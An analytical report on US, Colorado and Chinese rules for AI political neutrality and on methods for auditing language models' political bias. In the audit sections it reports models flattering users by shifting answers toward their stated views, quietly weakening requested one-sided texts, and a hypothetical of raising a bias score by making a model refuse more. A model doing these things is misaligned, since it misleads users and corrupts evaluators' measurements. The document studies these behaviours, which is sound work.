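The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that a model does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

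That exception is wide. A user can ask for a partisan leaflet and get one, and a developer can disclose its judgments by publishing the system prompt, specification or test results. A company that published a plainly left-wing or right-wing specification might therefore satisfy the second principle, although its model's factual answers would still have to satisfy the first.

The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Anyone could check the second example by sending both requests, without knowing what the developer wanted.

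The ban itself does depend on the developer's intent. The first example is evidently Google's Gemini. Google explained in 2024 that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It intended the diversity but not the female pope, so whether it "intentionally encoded" a judgment depends on which of the two is meant. Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions would probably be lawful under this wording, because xAI said that nobody had instructed the model to do it.

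The two principles can also conflict. The order's definition of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which the first principle already prohibits, but it also covers incorporating concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If a user asks what psychologists have found about unconscious bias, a truthful answer has to describe the concept, and an agency would have to decide whether that description serves a dogma.

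### What vendors have to hand over

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies in December which documents to request. The memo, known as M-26-04, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Some documents are compulsory, and agencies can ask for more if the planned use calls for it:

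| Document | Compulsory? | What it could reveal about an embedded position |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Little: it covers what customers may do |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | A summary of training, known risks and benchmark scores |
| User guides and a way to send feedback | Yes | Nothing until users report slanted answers |
| System prompts | No | Written instructions, but not positions in the weights |
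| Types of output that filters block | No | Subjects the product avoids, if the filters cause it |
| Changes made to comply with another government's rules | No | Deliberate restrictions that the vendor knows about |
| Bias tests, such as paired prompts | No | Slant on the topics the vendor chose to test |

The row on other governments' rules covers U.S. states such as Colorado as well as foreign countries such as China, because Vought refers to any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government".

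An official can easily see whether the documents have arrived, but it is harder to tell whether the model is neutral, because the evidence comes from the seller. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring too little scrutiny of existing contracts. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid demanding a model's weights "where practicable", so they will rarely be able to inspect its internals. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance doesn't forbid buying any particular model.

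The memo does not name banned models or wrong answers, which makes it harder to enforce but also much harder to abuse. Agencies do gain some leverage, because contracts must make the requirements material to payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the executive order the vendor then pays for removing the system.

The memo encourages but doesn't require agencies to apply it to national security systems. It doesn't cover models under free open-source licences, which agencies should check themselves. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

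### Why contractors resisted the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for much of the federal government, turned the principles into contract language. It circulated a first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the spring. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that this version banned intentionally encoded ideological judgments, gave diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of dogma, and let the government test models against secret benchmarks. The firm objected that it had no standard for distinguishing "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. Some state laws push companies to test their systems for bias between demographic groups, and a federal official could have treated those tests as forbidden ideology.

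A revised draft in June still barred embedded ideological judgments. It drew more than 75 comments, and the most practical objection was that companies would be held responsible for models they didn't control. For example, a small company that built a benefits helpline for an agency on a rented foundation model would have been responsible for the model's neutrality, despite having no say in its training.

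Palantir, which supplies government with software that runs other companies' models, called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (K. Sophie Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A coalition of contractors wrote that such companies "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Nvidia worried instead about the draft's requirement that contractors pass some duties on to their suppliers, since a publisher of an open-weight model may have no dealings with the government at all.

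The government's best reply is that its agreement is only with the contractor, which can choose among models, test them before bidding and demand promises from its own supplier. That justifies requiring the contractor to choose carefully, but not requiring it to guarantee neutrality.

GSA more or less accepted this. The clause it issued in the autumn, mandatory from 19 October 2026, applies only to AI the government is buying. It asks contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledge uncertainty. It drops the ban on embedding ideological judgments, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The government may still test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Contractors must report within seven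 days any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's bill for removing the system can't exceed a quarter of the value of the affected order.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and told Will, in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), that it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". GSA can't drop the principles altogether while the executive order stands, and contractors must still supply documents about them on request.

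"Reasonable efforts" are easier to check than an absence of intended bias, because a contractor can keep records of which models it compared, what it tested and how it configured the product. The notice requirement is harder to apply, because a contractor can't report an increase in bias until it knows about it. If the developer updates a rented model without notice, our helpline company may learn of a new slant from a caller's complaint. The seven days would be little use if nobody had measured the old version's slant.

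The government can test a model's answers without evidence of intent, but it has to define "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and feared it could become code for content that officials dislike. The clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem. Private buyers have similar freedom to stop using a product, but a vendor that depends on federal contracts could find it safer to guess an official's preferences than to argue about what bias means.

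### The Pentagon's version

In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that made "model objectivity" a criterion for buying models. *Governance as a "Blocker"* criticises the strategy for giving this undefined term such prominence in procurement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning". Mark Dalton of the free-market R Street Institute agreed that military AI needs factual accuracy, but told *Tech leader* that the requirement mixed technical needs with political positioning. He asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

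Dalton has a point. An analyst judging whether a neighbouring army is preparing to invade has incomplete evidence and must weigh the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing an invasion, with no neutral answer to copy. The best defence of Hegseth's rule is the narrower claim that a model shouldn't shade its estimate for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Commanders could check this over time by comparing the model's forecasts with what happened.

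The department's newer guidance, a memo of 20 October 2026 from its director of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, makes compliance with the White House's principles mandatory. It supplies three templates: a form for the office that needs the model to select the transparency requirements, wording that tells bidders which documents to send, and contract language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that military departments and agencies may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The guidance repeats OMB's warning that companies closer to the original developer generally have more information. An auditor could see whether an office used the templates, but a bidder two steps removed from the developer might fill them in honestly and still disclose very little.

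### The FTC's theory of deception, step by step

A government has more freedom to choose its own tools than to regulate everyone else's. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), who oppose the administration's wider policy, concede that the 2025 order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. The order said that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in ...". A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, proposed something close to such regulation.

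The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something material to the consumer's choice. In December 2025 another executive order told the agency to explain how this applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a draft on 1 July 2026 (FTC, 2026).

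Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's account, summarizes the FTC's reasoning. The FTC believes AI companies have told the public, explicitly and by implication, that their systems aim to do what users ask or would expect, within technical limits. Its evidence includes marketing, such as xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The FTC concludes that consumers can reasonably expect answers free of hidden ideological aims.

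The FTC reasons that a company may deceive consumers if it steers answers towards an objective they didn't request and wouldn't expect. Its example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". Developers might also steer answers to satisfy public pressure or comply with a state law, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

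A *hallucination*, a false statement a model produces because of technical limits, is not deception in itself, though a company could still break the law by understating how often its model hallucinates. The FTC also does not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

A company can avoid liability if it discloses what it steers its model toward, prominently enough to change what users expect. The further the steering departs from normal expectations, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. A line in the terms of service probably wouldn't be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts.

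In the hiring example, whether the FTC would object depends largely on the developer's intent. Suppose a manager asks a model whether the women in the company's records left more often than the men, and it answers that the rates were the same, when 30 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men left. This wrong answer could have any of three causes, and the manager couldn't tell from the answer which it was. The model may have misread the records, which is exempt. The developer may have secretly trained it to play down differences between groups, which the FTC would call deception. Or ordinary training against stereotypes may have spread to accurate figures without anyone noticing, as safety refusals spread to harmless leaflets. This third case is probably exempt too, because the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering.

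The draft also describes a company's motives for deceiving people as irrelevant. That is consistent with requiring the steering to be deliberate, because a company can steer on purpose for money, politics or fear of a lawsuit. But the FTC would still need evidence that the steering was deliberate, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's training records and internal messages.

The theory fits open refusals poorly, because a user knows when the model has declined to write a leaflet. The draft would matter more for slanted summaries or missing facts, which users are less likely to notice.

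The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, so the details may have changed in any later version.

### The First Amendment objections

Most of the legal criticism relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. Texas wanted to correct feeds it thought were biased against conservatives. The Court sent the cases back to lower courts but said that selecting and arranging posts is protected expression and that it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance".

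The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argues that a model specification contains the same kind of choices as a platform's rules on posts. OpenAI's specification, for example, lists which sources its models should rely on and which extremist material they should avoid. Public Knowledge and its co-authors imagine the policy applied to newspapers. An agency would note that papers promise the truth, decide one has put ideology first, and order it to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. They think nobody would call that consumer protection, and they warn that a later administration could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

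Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not editorial judgment. The agency could add that Texas tried to control which posts platforms carried, whereas the FTC's policy would let a company keep any slant it disclosed to its customers. It could also cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she doubted that every decision a platform hands to an AI tool still expresses a human choice. That argument is weak against a specification that people wrote line by line. It is stronger for a slant that nobody chose, but the FTC's draft largely exempts such slants.

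Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank, dispute the distinction between a promise and an answer. They argue that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". In 2004 campaigners asked the agency to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he couldn't judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopaedias have promised impartiality for a century, and the FTC hasn't checked their articles.

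The FTC has precedents for separating an advertisement from the work it advertises. In 1967 it acted against the publisher Rodale Press for advertising that a health book would answer any health problem, but it did not challenge the book's contents. Szóka and colleagues accept that case but think it covers only health claims that are easy to disprove. They also note that in a later FTC case over a book on diabetes, the court declined to assess the book's medical claims but found two actionable misrepresentations in its advertising.

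I think the FTC's strongest case would be one where it didn't have to decide what a good answer looks like. Suppose a company advertised unslanted answers but told staff in an internal memo to train the model to understate a particular figure. The FTC could prove that the memo contradicted the advertisement without a theory of neutrality. So the policy is easiest to defend under the First Amendment when the agency has evidence of intent, which outsiders can't get by questioning the model. If the FTC relied on the model's answers alone, it would come much closer to deciding which answers are good, as its critics fear.

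The critics have other objections, and the FTC could answer some better than others.

Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that the FTC wrongly treats a model as if it had true outputs that developers then alter, and that every useful model depends on developers' choices about its outputs. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) also urged the agency to base any policy on an accurate account of how models work. The criticism is right about training, but the FTC doesn't strictly need a neutral baseline, because it could compare what a company told consumers with what it deliberately trained the model to do. The draft concedes that bias may be hard to define, and treats "a singular ideological objective over all else" as unacceptable, though few real models would be that extreme.

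The ACLU and Public Knowledge point out that the FTC cites no survey showing what people expect. The ACLU cites a British poll in which 91 per cent of adults wanted AI systems to treat people fairly. The FTC can answer that American courts let it decide what an advertisement plainly implies. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a Washington think tank, also gives the FTC some support by calling the integrity of AI answers a consumer protection issue. But claiming that a whole industry has made an implied promise goes further than claiming that a single advertisement has. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), a law firm's note, finds that the draft leaves a gap between older cases about exaggerated claims for software and its own concern with ideological steering. A consumer survey would cost little and could support either side.

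Under compelled-speech doctrine, the government can usually make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that the FTC wants more than this, because a company would have to announce that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy. The FTC could answer that companies choose their own wording and need no disclaimer if they don't steer their models' answers. A less intrusive rule, which the groups partly endorse, would require companies to disclose existing facts, such as training data sources or the system prompt. In a 2026 study they cite, 89 per cent of participants wanted some transparency about system prompts. Disclosing system prompts would have exposed Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, but it wouldn't reveal a position trained into a model's weights.

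The draft warns about "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", and the December 2025 order behind it builds on the earlier "woke AI" order, which names left-wing ideas such as "systemic racism" among its targets. The critics conclude from this that the policy itself discriminates by viewpoint. The FTC's best answer is that its general reasoning covers any hidden agenda. That reasoning applies to the Grok instruction about as well as it does to the FTC's own example, if xAI's advertising promised unfiltered truth at the time. If the FTC were willing to investigate that kind of steering, that would be better evidence of neutrality than changing the draft's wording.

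### The conflict with Colorado

Colorado's original AI Act gave AI companies broad duties to avoid output that might lead to *disparate impact*, worse results for one group than another, even if unintended. These duties could apply even when the harm came from a customer's foreseeable use. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC also objects to the replacement, SB 26-189, because it could make AI companies liable for their customers' discrimination.

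The FTC worries that a developer facing such liability will change its model's answers without telling users. It would treat that as deception and would not accept compliance with state law as a defence. It adds that federal law overrides, or *pre-empts*, a state law that requires a company to deceive people.

The ACLU answers that discrimination in hiring or lending is conduct, so a law against it doesn't force a model to state falsehoods and may even improve accuracy. Its example is a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The ACLU also cites the FTC's concession that reasonable consumers don't expect output that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, and argues that illegal discrimination falls in that category.

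That does not address the case of the manager who asked a factual question and got a wrong answer, because the developer's fear of liability could distort information as well as decisions.

Nobody has identified a state law that requires deception, and Public Knowledge and its co-authors add that a policy statement can't override state law because it doesn't have the force of law. The FTC's best reply, which Arnold & Porter anticipate, is that a state law can be an obstacle to federal law without directly contradicting it. Colorado's law, for example, might push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. But the FTC's own remedy undermines this argument, because a developer could usually obey Colorado's law and tell users that it had done so. The agency hasn't made clear whether a general notice about complying with anti-discrimination law would be enough.

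Some opponents of state AI laws don't want this solution either. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) warn that replacing many regulators with one doesn't help if the result still burdens expression.

An auditor can check for disparate impact without knowing what anyone intended, which gives it a practical advantage over the FTC's approach. If a hiring tool recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the gap is visible in the results. The gap doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, since the applicants may differ.

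### China's required values and refusal tests

Chinese regulators name the values themselves and require developers to show that their models conform to them. The rule on "core socialist values" comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. Article 4 also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. It requires developers to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, two aims that American officials treat as conflicting. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

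China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and has developers build three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
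|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Developers reportedly prepare 5,000 to 10,000 forbidden prompts, far more than the published minimum. The third bank covers China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, as well as topics such as sex, age and health, so a developer can't pass by having its model refuse everything political. The model has to answer some of these questions acceptably. This may help explain why Chinese models so often use official phrasing or leave out criticism where one might expect a refusal.

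Compliance with these thresholds is easy to measure. A model that refuses 94 per cent of the forbidden sample fails, whatever its developer intended. But the test shows only whether the model's refusals match the official list, under which a call for terrorism and an argument against one-party rule count as the same kind of failure. Officials have plenty of discretion in interpreting terms such as "national unity", and outsiders can't repeat the tests because developers don't publish their question banks.

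The Measures exempt services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China. But a developer may train one set of weights to pass the assessment and release the same weights abroad. Users in countries where these rules don't apply can then get a model that still has the restrictions, as the Oversight Board's results for DeepSeek on Google's cloud suggest.

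## Measuring a model's positions by questioning it

A rule that requires neutrality is only useful if someone can check whether models comply. American agencies may ask vendors for bias tests, and Chinese regulators set pass marks for banks of questions. Both methods depend on *black-box audits*, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who can send requests to a model can run one. The tester must decide what to ask and how to score the answers, and these choices can affect the result as much as the model does.

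### Opinion questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places respondents on two scales, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian.

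Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found twelve studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force the model to pick an option. When the researchers left out that instruction, even the most compliant of their ten models failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the statements, and three GPT models never picked one. In 95 of the 100 unusable answers the researchers read, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides. Forcing such a model to choose produces a position it would not have taken by default.

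Results also depend on how the tester pressures the model to choose an answer. Some of the prompts included a threat that the user would lose their job, or that their grandmother would die, unless the model chose. GPT-4 almost never chose under any of these prompts. Llama 2 chose when given plain instructions but stopped when threats were added.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5's response to the statement that sex outside marriage is usually immoral changed from agreement to disagreement when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Its answers reversed like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and those of the open model Mistral 7B did so on 14. Rephrasing the prompt could shift each model's place on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

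The researchers then asked the same two models to write a blog post or similar text taking a clear side on each statement. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in its writing. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing, which suggests that the format itself pushes models towards one answer, whatever the statement. These models are old, and Röttger and colleagues thought later ones might be more stable. Their advice still seems sound. They recommended testing a model the way people will use it, varying the wording, and claiming only that the result holds for that use.

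*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices can't capture a full political view, but uses the quiz because it allows consistent comparison on a large scale. It also cites evidence that a model leans in the same direction across questionnaires. The rewording experiment gives this some support, since both models moved around the compass but stayed in its left-libertarian quarter.

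It's less clear what that direction predicts. A 2026 study by Barmettler found that most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Questionnaires come closest to ordinary use when they contain questions people might really ask a chatbot. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes such a test, in which several leading chatbots responded to statements from the quizzes that help Danish voters choose a candidate. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice.

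### Writing tasks

People who use a writing app usually ask it for an essay, a speech or a leaflet, and rarely ask whether it agrees with a statement. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from requests that real users had sent to chatbots. They collected 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about [ISSUE]", and kept the users' spelling mistakes. They worded each of 212 political issues in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every template with every wording gives about 2.49 million prompts. Anyone can add an issue, such as Thai conscription, and see what the models write.

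The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, placed every answer on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. It often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a pro answer for a con one. If at least half of a model's answers on an issue had the same label, the researchers counted that label as the model's stance.

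A *default stance* is the stance a model takes when nobody has asked for one. All eight models had one on at least 70 per cent of the issues, though it was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini was consistently positive or negative on 111 of the 212 issues. Some of those stances are welcome, since few people want a model to be neutral about domestic violence. The model was neutral on the ethics of abortion but consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

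The positive and negative wordings show whether a user can override the default. GPT-4o-mini wrote positively on request for 167 issues and negatively for 197, but it often added an unrequested point for the other side. The more positive its default text on an issue was, the harder it was to get a purely negative one. A user who wants a leaflet against a policy that the model writes about positively by default may therefore get a weaker one without seeing a refusal.

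To compare the models with voters, the researchers subtracted the share of answers against an issue from the share in favour. If a model supports a policy in 70 per cent of its answers and opposes it in 10 per cent, it scores +0.6. They scored Democrats and Republicans the same way, using data from a website where volunteers vote on issues. Of the 20 issues the researchers could match, the models were closer to Democrats on 17. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The models opposed the death penalty more than either party did, scoring about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly split.

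Twenty issues are too few to represent American politics, the voters were volunteers, and the models date from late 2024. The comparison also doesn't explain the lean, which could be a side effect of training for truthfulness or kindness. The models were remarkably similar, but they differed most on two issues that both concerned Chinese politics. The Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, was neutral or positive on these issues, while the others were critical. A test with no questions about China would not have shown the clearest difference between the models.

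### Paired prompts

IssueBench tests for a lean when the user hasn't taken a side, while a paired-prompt test measures whether a model helps both sides equally when users have taken one. Anthropic published a paired-prompt test in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs, each making the same kind of request from two opposed political positions. The pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from American politics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence.

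Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A pair is even-handed if both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also checked whether an answer acknowledged opposing arguments and whether it was a refusal. The scores for even-handedness were:

| Model | Even-handedness |
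|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal, but the models were tested under different conditions. The Claude models ran with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, which includes instructions to be even-handed. Grok and Llama also had their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can change the scores appreciably, so a deployer who gives Claude a different prompt can't assume it will still score 94 or 95 per cent.

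Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 might favour the company's own products when grading them, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. This makes simple favouritism less likely, although two models trained on similar text could still miss the same slant.

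The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, one grader, GPT-5, sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Scores can depend heavily on how a test treats such answers and outright refusals.

In an invented set of 100 pairs, a model answers both sides equally well in 80, gives one side a worse answer in 12, and refuses both sides in the remaining 8. Its score depends on the rule for double refusals:

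| Rule for double refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as even | 88 ÷ 100 | 88% |
| Count them as failures | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 80 ÷ 92 | about 87% |

Suppose the developer retrains the model to refuse both sides in the 12 unequal pairs too. Its score rises to 100 per cent under the first rule, and also if the tester leaves out double refusals, because all 80 remaining pairs are equal. Only the rule that counts double refusals as failures keeps the score at 80 per cent and so doesn't reward the developer for making the model less useful. That rule has a drawback, since some double refusals are right, for example when both requests are for a threatening letter to a judge. Publishing the three counts separately would avoid the problem.

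The score also doesn't show direction. Six unequal pairs favouring the left and six favouring the right would give the same total as twelve favouring the left, but the even split would suggest inconsistency rather than a slant. A model can also do well on pairs and still lean when the request is neutral. GPT-4o-mini wrote for either side of most issues on request, yet had a positive or negative default on more than half of them.

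### OpenAI's test and its yardstick

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. The neutral question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded".

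The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing a political question without a good reason

OpenAI's bias evaluation produces a score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The worst scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias. Charged questions caused more, especially liberal ones.

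OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, for example, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 10 per cent of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because slanted political questions are rare, but an overseer would need the rate among political answers.

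The test covers American English and leaves out web search. In Edwards (2025), *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a critic argues that the paper reveals something different from what OpenAI's talk of objectivity suggests. Two of the five listed faults concern how the model responds to the user's politics and only one concerns balance between viewpoints, which gives this argument some support.

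Each company chose a measure of political bias that matches what it trains its models to do. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints, and its test rewards equal help for both sides. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to stay objective when a user is angry, and its test measures that. This is reasonable for finding faults in a product, because developers know their own goals best, but it's a weaker basis for comparing companies. Anthropic cautions that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

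### Who gets an answer, and which one

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) measured separately whether a system takes a position and what that position is. The experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each conversation, a simulated user revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Scripts on the same topic differed only in the user's view.

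Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decide whether an answer takes a position. If it does, they place it on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer that sets out both sides without choosing counts as a refusal. Many tests would score such an answer as 5, the middle of the scale, which can make very different systems look alike. On those tests, a system that refuses everyone would average 5, and so would one that gives liberals answers scored 9 and conservatives answers scored 1.

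On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases:

| System | Answers that took no position | Lowest and highest average across groups of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate, from few answers |
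| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and moved towards the user's view, though it gave strongly conservative users only moderate answers. Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its responses to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of its responses to everyone else. Because Claude took a position so rarely, the experiment is better evidence of which users it answers than of whether its position changes with the user.

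These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's figures, in which two earlier Claude models refused only 3 and 5 per cent of political prompts. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of refusal. Anthropic trains Claude not to share its own opinion on subjects like abortion, and its test doesn't count withholding an opinion as refusing if the answer is helpful, but Timoneda does. GPT-5.5 looks open in this experiment because it says what it thinks about abortion, but OpenAI's own test counts personal political opinions as a fault. Both definitions of refusal are valid, but anyone who compares Anthropic's refusal rates with Timoneda's without reading the definitions will draw the wrong conclusion.

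Users also sometimes learned something about a model's lean even when it refused to answer. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion. But by the user's last remark before the question, it had already sided with both strongly conservative users, where its replies averaged 2.9, and strong liberals, where they averaged 6.9.

All six systems adapted their answers to the user when the subject was pineapple on pizza, so a lack of ability doesn't explain their restraint about politics. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser. Most held to the scientific consensus on climate change for every user. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to climate sceptics, and Grok moved towards the sceptics' view. On a scale where 10 is the consensus, Grok averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics.

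The study covers five topics in one language. A human coder's scores were within one point of the AI judges' for 78 per cent of the answers checked. The study still shows a gap in both companies' tests. They send one prompt at a time, so they can't show how a model's answers change as it learns about the user.

### How far instructions can move a model

Deployers usually add a system prompt, which can greatly change a model's political answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models 70 questionnaire statements under each of 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to radical, and with no persona. They ran each combination ten times and collected 63,700 answers.

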